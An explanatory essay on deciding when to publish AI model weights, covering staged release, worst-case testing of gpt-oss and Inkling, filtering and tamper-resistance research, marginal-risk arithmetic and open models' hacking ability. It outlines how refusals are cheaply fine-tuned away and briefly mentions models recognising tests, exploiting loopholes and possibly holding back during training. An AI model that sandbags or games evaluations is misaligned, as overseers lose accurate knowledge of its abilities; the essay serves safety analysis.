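A developer that releases a model in stages needs a rule for when to move to the next stage. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab proposes that developers "choose the most open option the evidence supports" and repeat the choice as evidence comes in. It wants them to judge both the model and how ready the world is for it. The company publishes open-weight models itself, and released its Inkling models after concluding that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

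The developer of a model that is very good at finding flaws in hospital software might first give access to the companies that make the software, then sell monitored access through an API, then let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's own servers. By then, the software companies may have fixed most of the flaws and hospitals may have installed the patches. The same weights would be less useful to an attacker, and the developer may be able to publish them. If the developer sees in its logs that customers are using the model to attack hospitals, it can stop or go back a stage.

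Thinking Machines Lab admits that while defenders need access to capable models to prepare, each widening of access also lets in more people who might misuse them. The stages also have to move quickly, because AI improves so fast that what defenders learn from one model may soon be out of date. The final stage should require much stronger evidence than the others, since it is the only one a developer cannot reverse.

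### A ceiling on what anyone may publish

Someone who distrusts all safeguards may prefer a fixed limit on a model's dangerous abilities. If testers found that a model exceeded the limit, its weights would stay private however well its safeguards had performed. This distrust has some basis. Developers have tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge, a technique called unlearning, but Tse and colleagues report that researchers broke the best methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. They add that the usual evaluations can make safeguards look more durable than they are.

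Writers on open weights tend to raise this idea without committing to it. *Beyond the Binary* asks whether some models will eventually be too capable to release safely at any tier of openness, and suggests that leaving most of the world without them may prove the safest course. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* asks whether people should campaign against publishing any model that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Amodei thinks the most powerful systems may come to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material and need harsher rules than he now proposes, but he thinks it is too early to write those rules.

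Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further. Their bill would ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, so developers would have no weights to publish for the models they were barred from building. danielms also wants frontier development to stop, but stresses that this doesn't require banning open weights.

A fixed ceiling goes out of date because defences improve and because withholding a set of weights protects almost nobody once comparable weights are public. Legislators could raise the ceiling as conditions changed, but the more readily they did so, the more it would resemble the zones.

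### One model under three rules

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a model called Heron. The table shows what would happen under each rule, depending on what the testers found.

| What testers find | Same test for all | Stricter standard for open weights | Fixed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability, even without safeguards | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| Dangerous ability, but refusals that survive six weeks of attacks | Publish | Limited access first, perhaps publish later | Keep private |
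| Dangerous ability, and refusals that come off in an afternoon | Keep private | Keep private | Keep private |

The rules give different results for a dangerous model whose safeguards seem to hold. Suppose Heron could have given a biology student substantial help with a deadly virus before its developer trained it to refuse. A tester applying the common test would see that the finished model doesn't help, even under attack, and could pass it. Tse and colleagues would have reason to be warier, because attackers with the weights can keep trying for years, including with methods that nobody has invented yet. Under their approach, the developer could host Heron or share it with vetted researchers, and publish it later if the refusals kept holding. Under a ceiling, only what Heron could do before the refusal training would count. The developer could sell access to Heron but could not publish the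 weights unless somebody raised the ceiling.

If the refusals can be removed in an afternoon, the verdicts agree only if the common test accounts for that. Under Anthropic's June framework, evaluators would ask whether a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe "as deployed", after allowing for active safeguards. A hosted Heron would get credit for its filters and account bans. A published Heron has neither, and a sensible evaluator would give little credit for refusals that anyone can remove. So the hosted version might pass and the published version fail under the same limit on risk. In practice, this would be the stricter standard for open weights that Tse and colleagues want.

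However, the framework also calls for holding models with equivalent capabilities to the same standards. An evaluator could conclude that both versions of Heron must get the same verdict, which would be either too harsh on the hosted version or too lenient on the published one. Lawmakers adopting the proposal would have to specify which reading was right. The choice of reading matters more now than the difference between the three rules, because Tse and colleagues find that most current safeguards fail once an attacker can alter the weights.

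### Anthropic's interest

The words "as deployed" are a better basis for criticizing Anthropic than the accusation that it wants a ban. Under that wording, a closed developer could count protections that an open developer cannot have, and Anthropic sells access to models with those protections.

Anthropic's main reply to the charge of self-interest is that it also asks for rules that would bind itself. Axios reports that in Massachusetts it supported a version of a safety bill that required independent tests every six months and let the attorney general sue companies that failed to comply, while OpenAI endorsed a version with neither provision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would also slow development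 at the leading companies. These measures would cost Anthropic something, which makes pure self-interest a less likely explanation. But a rich company can afford costs that would put a smaller rival out of business. Mishcon de Reya is right that AI laboratories should not set the thresholds alone.

Some developers of open models also accept the case for testing first, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. Thinking Machines Lab calls robust safety testing a necessary part of its release process, and Z.ai put its name to a framework under which some models would stay unpublished. Giving closed models credit for their filters and monitoring is fair if those protections work, and someone other than the company selling them should check that they do.

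## What tests can show about a model whose weights will be public

Developers usually test the version of a model that they plan to release. They send it dangerous requests, count the refusals and grade any answers it gives. This is a fair test of a closed model, because customers will use the same model behind the same filters. But anyone who downloads a model's weights can change the model before using it, so an ordinary test covers a version that the most dangerous users won't run.

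A model can score much higher on a test of dangerous capabilities once its safeguards are removed. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI gave its gpt-oss model a set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The model scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to get better at biology, and the copy beat human experts, who scored roughly 20%. An evaluator who saw only the zero might have thought the model knew nothing about the subject. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the difference between versions with and without safeguards grows with the size of the model, so ordinary tests should become more misleading as open models improve.

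Worst-case testing is an attempt to measure what a capable misuser could get out of a model. Testers remove the model's safeguards or train it towards harm, then see what it can do.

### From a threat to a verdict

Testers first have to decide what kind of attacker to assume. A state weapons programme and a student with a laptop would get very different things out of the same weights. Zhang argues that developers often leave this choice vague, and wants them to describe the attacker by six attributes before they run any tests: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Medical researchers do something similar when they register their analysis plan before a trial. A developer that chooses after testing can pick an attacker weak enough to make its model look safe. Testers should usually assume a strong attacker, even if they mainly worry about amateurs,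 because a skilled team can alter the model and post its copy for everyone else to use.

The testers then do what this attacker would. They remove the model's refusals, and may also train it on the dangerous subject and give it tools such as a web browser, before measuring its abilities. Having the model help make a real weapon as a test would be irresponsible, so testers use stand-in tasks, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure or breaking into a practice network.

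A score of 60% on such a test means little by itself, so testers compare the altered model with human experts, closed models already assessed for danger, and open models already available to download. The comparison with existing models gives an idea of the marginal risk of release. Someone then has to judge whether that risk is acceptable, preferably against a standard they set before seeing the scores.

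### The gpt-oss study

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, along with the first full example of worst-case testing. OpenAI assumed an attacker who understood machine learning, could collect specialist data and could spend more than a million dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. It tested biology and hacking, but left out AI self-improvement because it thought the model was far from dangerous in that area.

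OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing requests. The altered model refused almost no unsafe requests and answered difficult science questions as well as before. For biology, OpenAI then trained it to search the web as it worked and gave it specialist material, including laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes to find. For hacking, OpenAI trained the model on 264 challenges from hacking competitions and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. OpenAI also blocked websites that contained the solutions.

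OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also used its own biology tests to compare gpt-oss with three open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Task | Result after training for harm |
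|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about creating a biological threat | Above human experts, below o3, about level with the other open models |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions that call for practical know-how | One point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory procedures | Below experts and o3, slightly above R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnose faults in procedures that are not online | Below o3, clearly above the other open models |
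| Professional hacking contests | Solve challenges kept out of training | Below o3, with little or no gain from the training |
| Simulated networks | Carry out an attack from start to finish | No success without hints, for any model tested |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more biology tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1 with a web browser.

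The extra training helped much less with hacking, partly because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. A well-funded group could make that many attempts while searching open-source code for flaws, they note, but doing so on a live system would risk discovery.

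"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to what people could do in biology but would not significantly advance the frontier. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

In the comparison with other open models, OpenAI trained only its own model for harm. This probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, which strengthens the conclusion that the release added little. Other weaknesses in the tests weaken that conclusion. A real attacker might have got more out of the weights than OpenAI did, because OpenAI used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and did not try to teach the model the biology documents it had filtered out of the original training data.

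The comparison with o3 is also less reassuring in biology. A month before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had started treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. So the altered gpt-oss was about as capable as a model not far below the High threshold. It was much further below the threshold in hacking, but that result is little guide to later open models. Within a year, Kimi K3 completed an entire attack on a different simulated network.

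### The Inkling assessment

Thinking Machines Lab published the weights of Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, on 15 July 2026. The lab first ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and did a fine-tuning study to find the worst the model could do.

Thinking Machines Lab's internal tests of Inkling covered weapons and hacking, including whether the model could apply its knowledge in realistic settings. They also covered a broad range of other misuse, and pairs of harmful and harmless requests that looked alike, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound. The lab reports that Inkling's results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

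Each outside tester examined a different risk. Scale AI looked for ways to make Inkling break the company's rules on general misuse. Handshake AI tested how the model responded to vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model detected it was being tested.

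Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) includes scores on two tests of refusals. On the adversarial part of FORTRESS, Inkling scored 78%, DeepSeek's V4-Pro 36% and the closed Claude Fable 5 96%. On StrongREJECT, all nine models compared scored between 98% and 99.8%, so the test barely distinguished them. These scores are useful to a company choosing a model for its customers but much less useful for judging what an attacker could do, because Inkling's better refusals would not help once someone had removed them.

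The company therefore also tested versions of Inkling with the refusals suppressed. The model card gives no scores for these versions, only the overall conclusion that Inkling did not offer material uplift beyond what open-weight models already provided. That is plausible, because Inkling trailed GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, on all three coding benchmarks in the card. But coding scores are only a rough indicator of hacking ability, and they don't indicate how capable a model is in biology.

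Thinking Machines Lab also asked whether a model with no more knowledge than its rivals might still be more useful to an attacker because it is easier to customise or can work from a photograph. Capability scores can miss such differences. Wallace and colleagues had listed ease of fine-tuning among the factors their study did not take into account.

According to its model card, Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests framed as role-play. The card recommends that businesses add their own filters, which is sensible, but an attacker who downloads the weights will not add them.

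### Removing refusals is cheap

Worst-case tests have to be strict because built-in safeguards are not durable enough for testers to give a developer credit for them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that refusals are so easy to remove that thousands of open-weight text models exist in versions fine-tuned to remove them. It adds that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Tse and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals unintentionally.

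Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. Developers can still try to make that so slow and expensive that most attackers give up.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

A refusal hides a model's knowledge, but a developer can also try to keep the model from learning dangerous things at all. An attacker would then have to teach it the subject. The best public test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, mainly at the research group EleutherAI and at AISI. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats.

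The filter first looked for suspicious terms. One version threw out any document containing at least two of them. In another, a small AI model reviewed the flagged documents from the last phase of training and kept the harmless ones. The first, stricter version removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

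The researchers tested what the models had learned with questions on topics close to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. The standard question set was a poor test because always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while blind guessing would score about 25%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their general knowledge did not suffer.

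The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted the attack for 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Circuit breaking, one of those added safeguards, scrambles a model's internal processing when a dangerous subject comes up. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopaedia articles.

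However, a filtered model could still use the answer when the researchers gave it a passage containing it, which is a serious weakness. An attacker might therefore get around some of the model's ignorance by connecting it to a search engine. Circuit breaking helped here, so the two methods work better together. But all their defences failed when the researchers fine-tuned a model and also gave it the relevant passages.

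The attack was also cheap. It took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost $340 at $10 per processor-hour. OpenAI had imagined an attacker with at least a million dollars. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run 10,000 steps can run more, but suggest that good data would be harder to get than computing power. They used a question set and documents that other researchers had spent more than $200,000 to make. Truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble, though a state laboratory might already have it.

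Larger developers have had mixed results from filtering training data. Anthropic trained models on data without information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that this cut accuracy on a test of harmful abilities by 33%, relative to the score from guessing, while preserving useful abilities. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's data and roughly halved what it used from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well at biology as o4-mini, a similar closed model trained without that halving, likely because the remaining data still taught it a lot of biology. Casper and colleagues say that results seem to depend on how a developer filters, and that developers often publish too little for anyone to compare methods.

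Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Making a virus more dangerous takes specific facts, and a developer can search for the documents that contain them. But attackers and defenders both need to know how to find flaws in software, and much of that skill comes from learning to program. Casper and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering can separate the attacker's knowledge from the defender's. So filtering, the most promising built-in safeguard, may do least about hacking, where the evidence that open models are dangerous is strongest.

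### Training a model to resist tampering

Other researchers leave the knowledge in the model and try to make the safeguard hard to remove. For example, they might simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and reward the model for staying safe afterwards. Tse and colleagues describe the goal as bringing the cost of removing the safeguard closer to the cost of training the model again.

So far nobody has come close. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer consistently undid such safeguards. They left one well-known method out of their own comparison because, in earlier tests, it had resisted attacks poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

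The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, hoping that an attacker would have to correct the errors first. They had an AI model rewrite thousands of scientific documents to include mistakes. This slowed the attacks slightly at best and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

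### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering gives a developer one model with a fixed set of abilities, which is why Anthropic calls it a "blunt instrument". A vaccine laboratory may need the virology that a developer wants to keep from the public, and training a second large model for such customers would cost too much.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026), by researchers at the company AE Studio working with Anthropic, describes a way around this. The method adds a small module to the model for each dangerous subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, but the rest of the model does so only some of the time, so most of the specialist knowledge collects in the module. A developer could keep the module for vetted laboratories and delete it before publishing the weights.

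The researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters that had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module worked almost as well as filtering that subject's data out before training. It worked better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels, as is true of much real data. The modules absorbed much of the unlabelled virology and nuclear physics data that filtering let through.

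They measure how well a model predicts text on a subject, then find the point in an ordinary model's training at which it predicted that text equally well. A score of 0.6 means the model predicts the text as well as the ordinary one did after 60% of its training. With half the labels missing, the modular model scored 0.60 on the deleted subjects and the filtered models scored 0.85. A model that scores 0.60 is still far from ignorant of the subject, though much of what the score measures is general skill with language.

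The researchers repeated the experiment with models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the deleted subject. But Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models still did better on that subject than the smaller ones. A big enough model could therefore cross a fixed red line even after losing its module.

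The attack in this study was small too. The researchers fine-tuned their models on about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a larger attack to recover some of the knowledge. They don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic has not used the method in the models it sells. For now, the results are a good reason to fund more research, but a developer couldn't use them to justify publishing a dangerous model.

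### What a pass leaves open

Testers can miss an ability that a model has. If a model fails after a week of hostile training, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used the wrong data or tools. OpenAI tried several other ways to improve gpt-oss's hacking, and none raised its scores by more than four percentage points. That is evidence of a real limit, but the methods all came from one company in one summer. O'Brien and colleagues say attacks like theirs can give only a lower bound on the worst that a model might do.

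Tests that stand in for dangerous tasks can also mislead. Someone who finds the error in a written procedure may still be unable to carry it out. Uplift trials measure the danger more directly, because they compare people who have a model's help with people who don't. OpenAI's results for gpt-oss came from question sets and practice challenges, not uplift trials.

A published model can also become more useful after the test. Someone may connect it to better search tools, have several copies divide up the work, or invent a cheaper way to fine-tune it. Tse and colleagues want developers to test again after any material change to a model's training or tools, but after publication other people make the changes, often in private.

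Some models can also tell when they are being tested, and might behave well only for that reason. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to recognise tests and to exploit loopholes in them, and that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed as a result. Worst-case testing partly deals with this, because training that rewards correct answers encourages the model to show what it can do. It would not help if the model also held back during that training.

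Even a well-designed test has statistical limits. If testers give a stripped model 300 attempts at a hacking task and it fails every time, they can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1% and each attempt were independent, someone who made 367 attempts on a private computer would have a 97.5% chance of succeeding at least once, and nobody else would notice the failures.

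### How sure a developer should be

How much confidence a developer needs depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose, using the invented figures from the earlier estimate of testing costs, that a model would bring $5 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would do $100 billion in damage. On a simple calculation, publishing the model is worthwhile if it has less than a 5% chance of causing the catastrophe. A closed developer offering the same benefits could accept a chance of up to 50% if it would notice the attack and shut the model down after a tenth of the damage. Most people would want a much lower risk in both cases, but being unable to shut the model down makes the standard ten times stricter.

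That reasoning works for a hacking campaign that depends on the model, but not for an epidemic, which would continue after the model was gone. The standard for an epidemic is still strict because the harm would be so large. If a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, the same $5 billion in benefits would justify only a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing one, and no set of laboratory questions can establish a probability that small.

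Closed developers also struggle to reach such confidence. Zhang quotes Anthropic as admitting in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic added that clearly ruling out the next level of danger might soon be "difficult or impossible". It could still release the model behind filters and monitoring, an option that open developers don't have.

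Suppose that delaying publication for six more months of testing would cost users $500 million in lost benefits, and that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. Waiting is therefore attractive when earlier tests leave real doubt about the model's safety, though less so if a rival is about to publish a similar model.

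Tests can't establish that a probability is tiny, so a developer should look for a wide margin. It could reasonably publish a model that still fails at a step no attacker can skip, even after more hostile training than any likely attacker could afford. Tse and colleagues also want developers to report how uncertain their estimates are. In 2025, gpt-oss had something like this kind of margin in hacking, because it could not get through any simulated network without hints. It did not have one in biology, where OpenAI's case for publishing relied heavily on the open models that people could already download.

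## How much risk one more open model adds

A new model's marginal risk is the expected harm if it is released minus the expected harm if it isn't. Expected harm is the damage an event would do multiplied by its probability. One way to estimate marginal risk is to compare the new model with those people can already download, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Suppose criminals using existing models would do $900 million of damage next year, and would do $1 billion if they also had the new one. Its marginal risk would be $100 million, even if they switched to it for nearly all their attacks, because they would have carried out most of those attacks anyway.

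Publishing the new model can also lower the expected harm if hospitals and software companies use it to fix flaws faster than criminals can exploit them.

### What an analyst has to show

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing marginal risk. An analyst names a threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The remaining steps are to present evidence that open models add to the risk, assess how easily defenders could respond, and state the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six, though they did not call the studies wrong. For example, a study can show that a model writes convincing scam emails without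 showing that scammers will steal more money, because spam filters may catch those emails as well as they catch ones written by people.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this, companies already paid outsiders to report flaws, and defenders could use the same models with better access to their own systems. They also knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models for this purpose. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People could already make such images in Photoshop, but only with skill. An open image model fine-tuned on one person's photographs lets almost anyone make them. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can realistically stop them from spreading,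 though websites can still remove versions tailored for abuse.

Kapoor and colleagues stated that the conclusion about hacking assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers. Much of the dispute over open models in 2026 is about whether those assumptions still hold.

The choice of baseline can decide how much risk an open model appears to add. Tse and colleagues say that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. A closed model's abilities count as accessible only if criminals can use them. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations, so an open model that matched it would give most criminals abilities they didn't have before, even though AI could already do the same things. But Kapoor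 and colleagues warn against assuming, without checking, that a closed model's safeguards work.

### Publishing six months early

Publishing a model's weights often makes its capabilities available sooner than they would have been anyway. Suppose a new open model would let criminals do an extra $50 million of damage a month. If another developer is certain to publish an equal model in six months, publishing now adds six months of damage, or $300 million. If the wait is equally likely to be six months or two years, the expected addition is 15 months of damage, or $750 million. A developer who argues that someone else would have published an equal model therefore needs a good estimate of when.

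The same discount applies to the benefits. If an equally capable open model is six months away, the release only gives researchers and businesses those capabilities six months earlier. Developers who count a model's harms only until a rival catches up should count its benefits over the same period.

This argument also has a problem when every developer makes it. If two companies publish equal models on the same day, each can truthfully say that its own release changed nothing, though the public now faces a danger it would not face if both had waited. A release may also lead a rival to publish an equal model sooner, because other developers can build on the weights or train their own models on the outputs. An analyst who treats the rival's release date as fixed will underestimate the marginal risk.

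### Twenty small steps

Small additions to risk can accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe is 1%, and that a developer may publish any model that raises the risk by up to one twentieth of its current level. If every release uses the full allowance, the risk compounds with each one.

| Releases | Total risk | Added by the latest release |
|---|---|---|
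| 0 | 1% | – |
| 1 | 1.05% | 0.05 percentage points |
| 10 | 1.63% | 0.08 percentage points |
| 15 | 2.08% | 0.10 percentage points |
| 20 | 2.65% | 0.13 percentage points |

The twentieth release adds two and a half times as much risk as the first, yet it passes the same test. Each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk while the cumulative risk from all the releases more than doubles. This could happen with real models, because gpt-oss became one of the open models that the next developer could compare its own with.

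The example probably overstates how fast risk would grow. A model no better than one already available adds very little risk, so most releases would add less than they are allowed to. The example also assumes that defences don't improve. If defenders could cut the risk by just under 5% between releases, it would stay at about 1%. So cumulative risk is most serious where new models arrive faster than people can adapt to them.

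### A relative standard or a red line

The rule in the example is a relative standard because it compares a model with what people already have. Thinking Machines Lab applied a relative standard when it published Inkling, reasoning that the model offered no material uplift beyond existing open models.

A relative standard avoids pointless refusals to release models. If ten equally capable models are already online, withholding an eleventh deprives honest users of a choice and barely inconveniences an attacker. A relative standard is also easier to apply, because testers can give two models the same tasks and compare the scores, but they can't measure the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Yet Tse and colleagues find that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with those already available.

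A red line is a fixed level of danger that a release must stay below, whatever other models can do. In the example, a line at 2% would let fourteen releases through and stop the fifteenth. A red line would also prevent one reckless developer from lowering the standard for everyone else. Under a relative standard, once a company publishes a very dangerous model, the next equally dangerous model looks harmless.

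The fifteenth developer could reasonably complain, because its model adds hardly more risk than the fourteenth, which was allowed. Like any fixed limit, this one also loses much of its value once someone has exceeded it.

A regulator could try to combine the two by fixing the baseline at one date. Developers would compare each new model with what was available on, say, 1 January 2026, and could raise the risk at most a twentieth above its level on that date. In the example, this amounts to a red line at 1.05% and has the same weaknesses, but testers can make comparisons instead of estimating probabilities.

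The better choice depends on whether people can recover from the harm. A relative standard is tolerable for hacking if defenders can repair the damage and catch up between releases. It is much harder to justify for epidemics, because a single mistake could kill millions before anyone adjusted the rule.

### How far open models trail

Open models are still less capable than the best closed ones. In October 2026 the top eight models on a leading ranking were all closed, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). The usual measure of the gap is how long ago a closed model first performed as well as the best open model.

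AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, did this for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of general ability. It used a separate index for hacking in Lee and Barry (2026), *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The most recent figure for general ability is in AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which gives the lag in days.

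| Source | Published | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's figures suggest that open models trail further in hacking than in general, but CAISI's suggest the reverse. The measured lag also depends a good deal on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a test whose questions are public, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be closer to the truth. The lag also varies with the developer's country, and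 Raschka found the best American open model 177 days behind.

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a long attack against a simulated company network, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it ran fewer such tests, and because a model can stall through poor planning as well as poor hacking. AISI also thinks its methods slightly underestimate what open models can do.

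Open models can partly make up for being less capable by being cheap to run. AISI calculates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though repetition helps only if the model has some chance of succeeding.

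Open models can become more dangerous even while their lag behind closed models stays the same. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has broadly held since July but that open models have become much better at hacking. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November. The model did about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security, though neither completed the hardest one. Closed models had made some of their largest jumps in hacking that spring, and about half a year later anyone could download a model with abilities that had only recently appeared.

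Open models' lag behind closed ones gives defenders time to prepare, but how much of the later harm to attribute to one open release depends on how soon the next equally capable open model appears. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro followed in November with at least comparable hacking ability, judging by AISI's results. If Z.ai had held GLM-5.3 back, attackers would have waited two or three months for something similar, assuming its release did not speed up Moonshot's work.

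### What GLM-5.3 added

Z.ai set out to make GLM-5.3 good at finding software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had the model practise this in controlled environments during training. Z.ai published the weights under a very permissive licence after two weeks of outside testing, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

On Z.ai's own hacking tests, GLM-5.3 is about level with Mythos 5 at finding and confirming flaws, but well behind at turning them into working attacks. According to a news-agency report by Baptista and Chen, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% to Mythos 5's 83.8% on the flaw-finding test, and 54.4% to 78.0% on the attack test. Given six hours, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

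In Anthropic's September report, Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do. Their best-known figure is that simple techniques got past those safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. This is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it looks, because attackers can remove even strong refusals from downloaded weights. But it does help show what attackers could have done without GLM-5.3. The same techniques failed against Claude, so attackers could not have used Claude's abilities instead, at least not that easily.

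Whether GLM-5.3 adds much risk depends more on what it can do when it complies with a request. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and that GLM-5.3 completed three at least once but never finished the other ten. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

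Epoch AI's researchers tested something closer to a real attack. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update that contains it, so anyone who studies the fix can work out the flaw and attack people who don't have the update yet. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) report using GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Human experts could already do this, but few criminals could hire one for $1,000. Software makers can respond by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and Kapoor and colleagues want analysts to count that kind of adjustment.

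Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in the autumn that the alarm was exaggerated and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April. He expected that attacks would have increased, but that this would have sped up an existing problem rather than caused a new kind of disaster. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its weights came out.

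Then software companies disclosed many critical flaws in a month some people called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by the argument but says he is nervous about it. He accepts that "fine" understates the expensive changes the software industry now has to make. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox flaw that Epoch AI's researchers exploited, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

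Lambert is right that GLM-5.3 did not cause the collapse some people had predicted for a model of its kind, but his conclusion about April doesn't follow. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3, defenders had been using Mythos Preview to find flaws for almost five months. That head start, which an April release would have taken away, may partly explain the calm in September.

### What attackers and defenders have done

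Evidence of how attackers actually use a model has to come from incidents, because tests show only what they could do with it. Lambert notes an increase in reported hacks in October, including a major incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and cites a Wall Street Journal report that incident responders were under strain. He cautions that hackers have robbed cryptocurrency companies for years, so those losses are a poor indicator of new harm to society.

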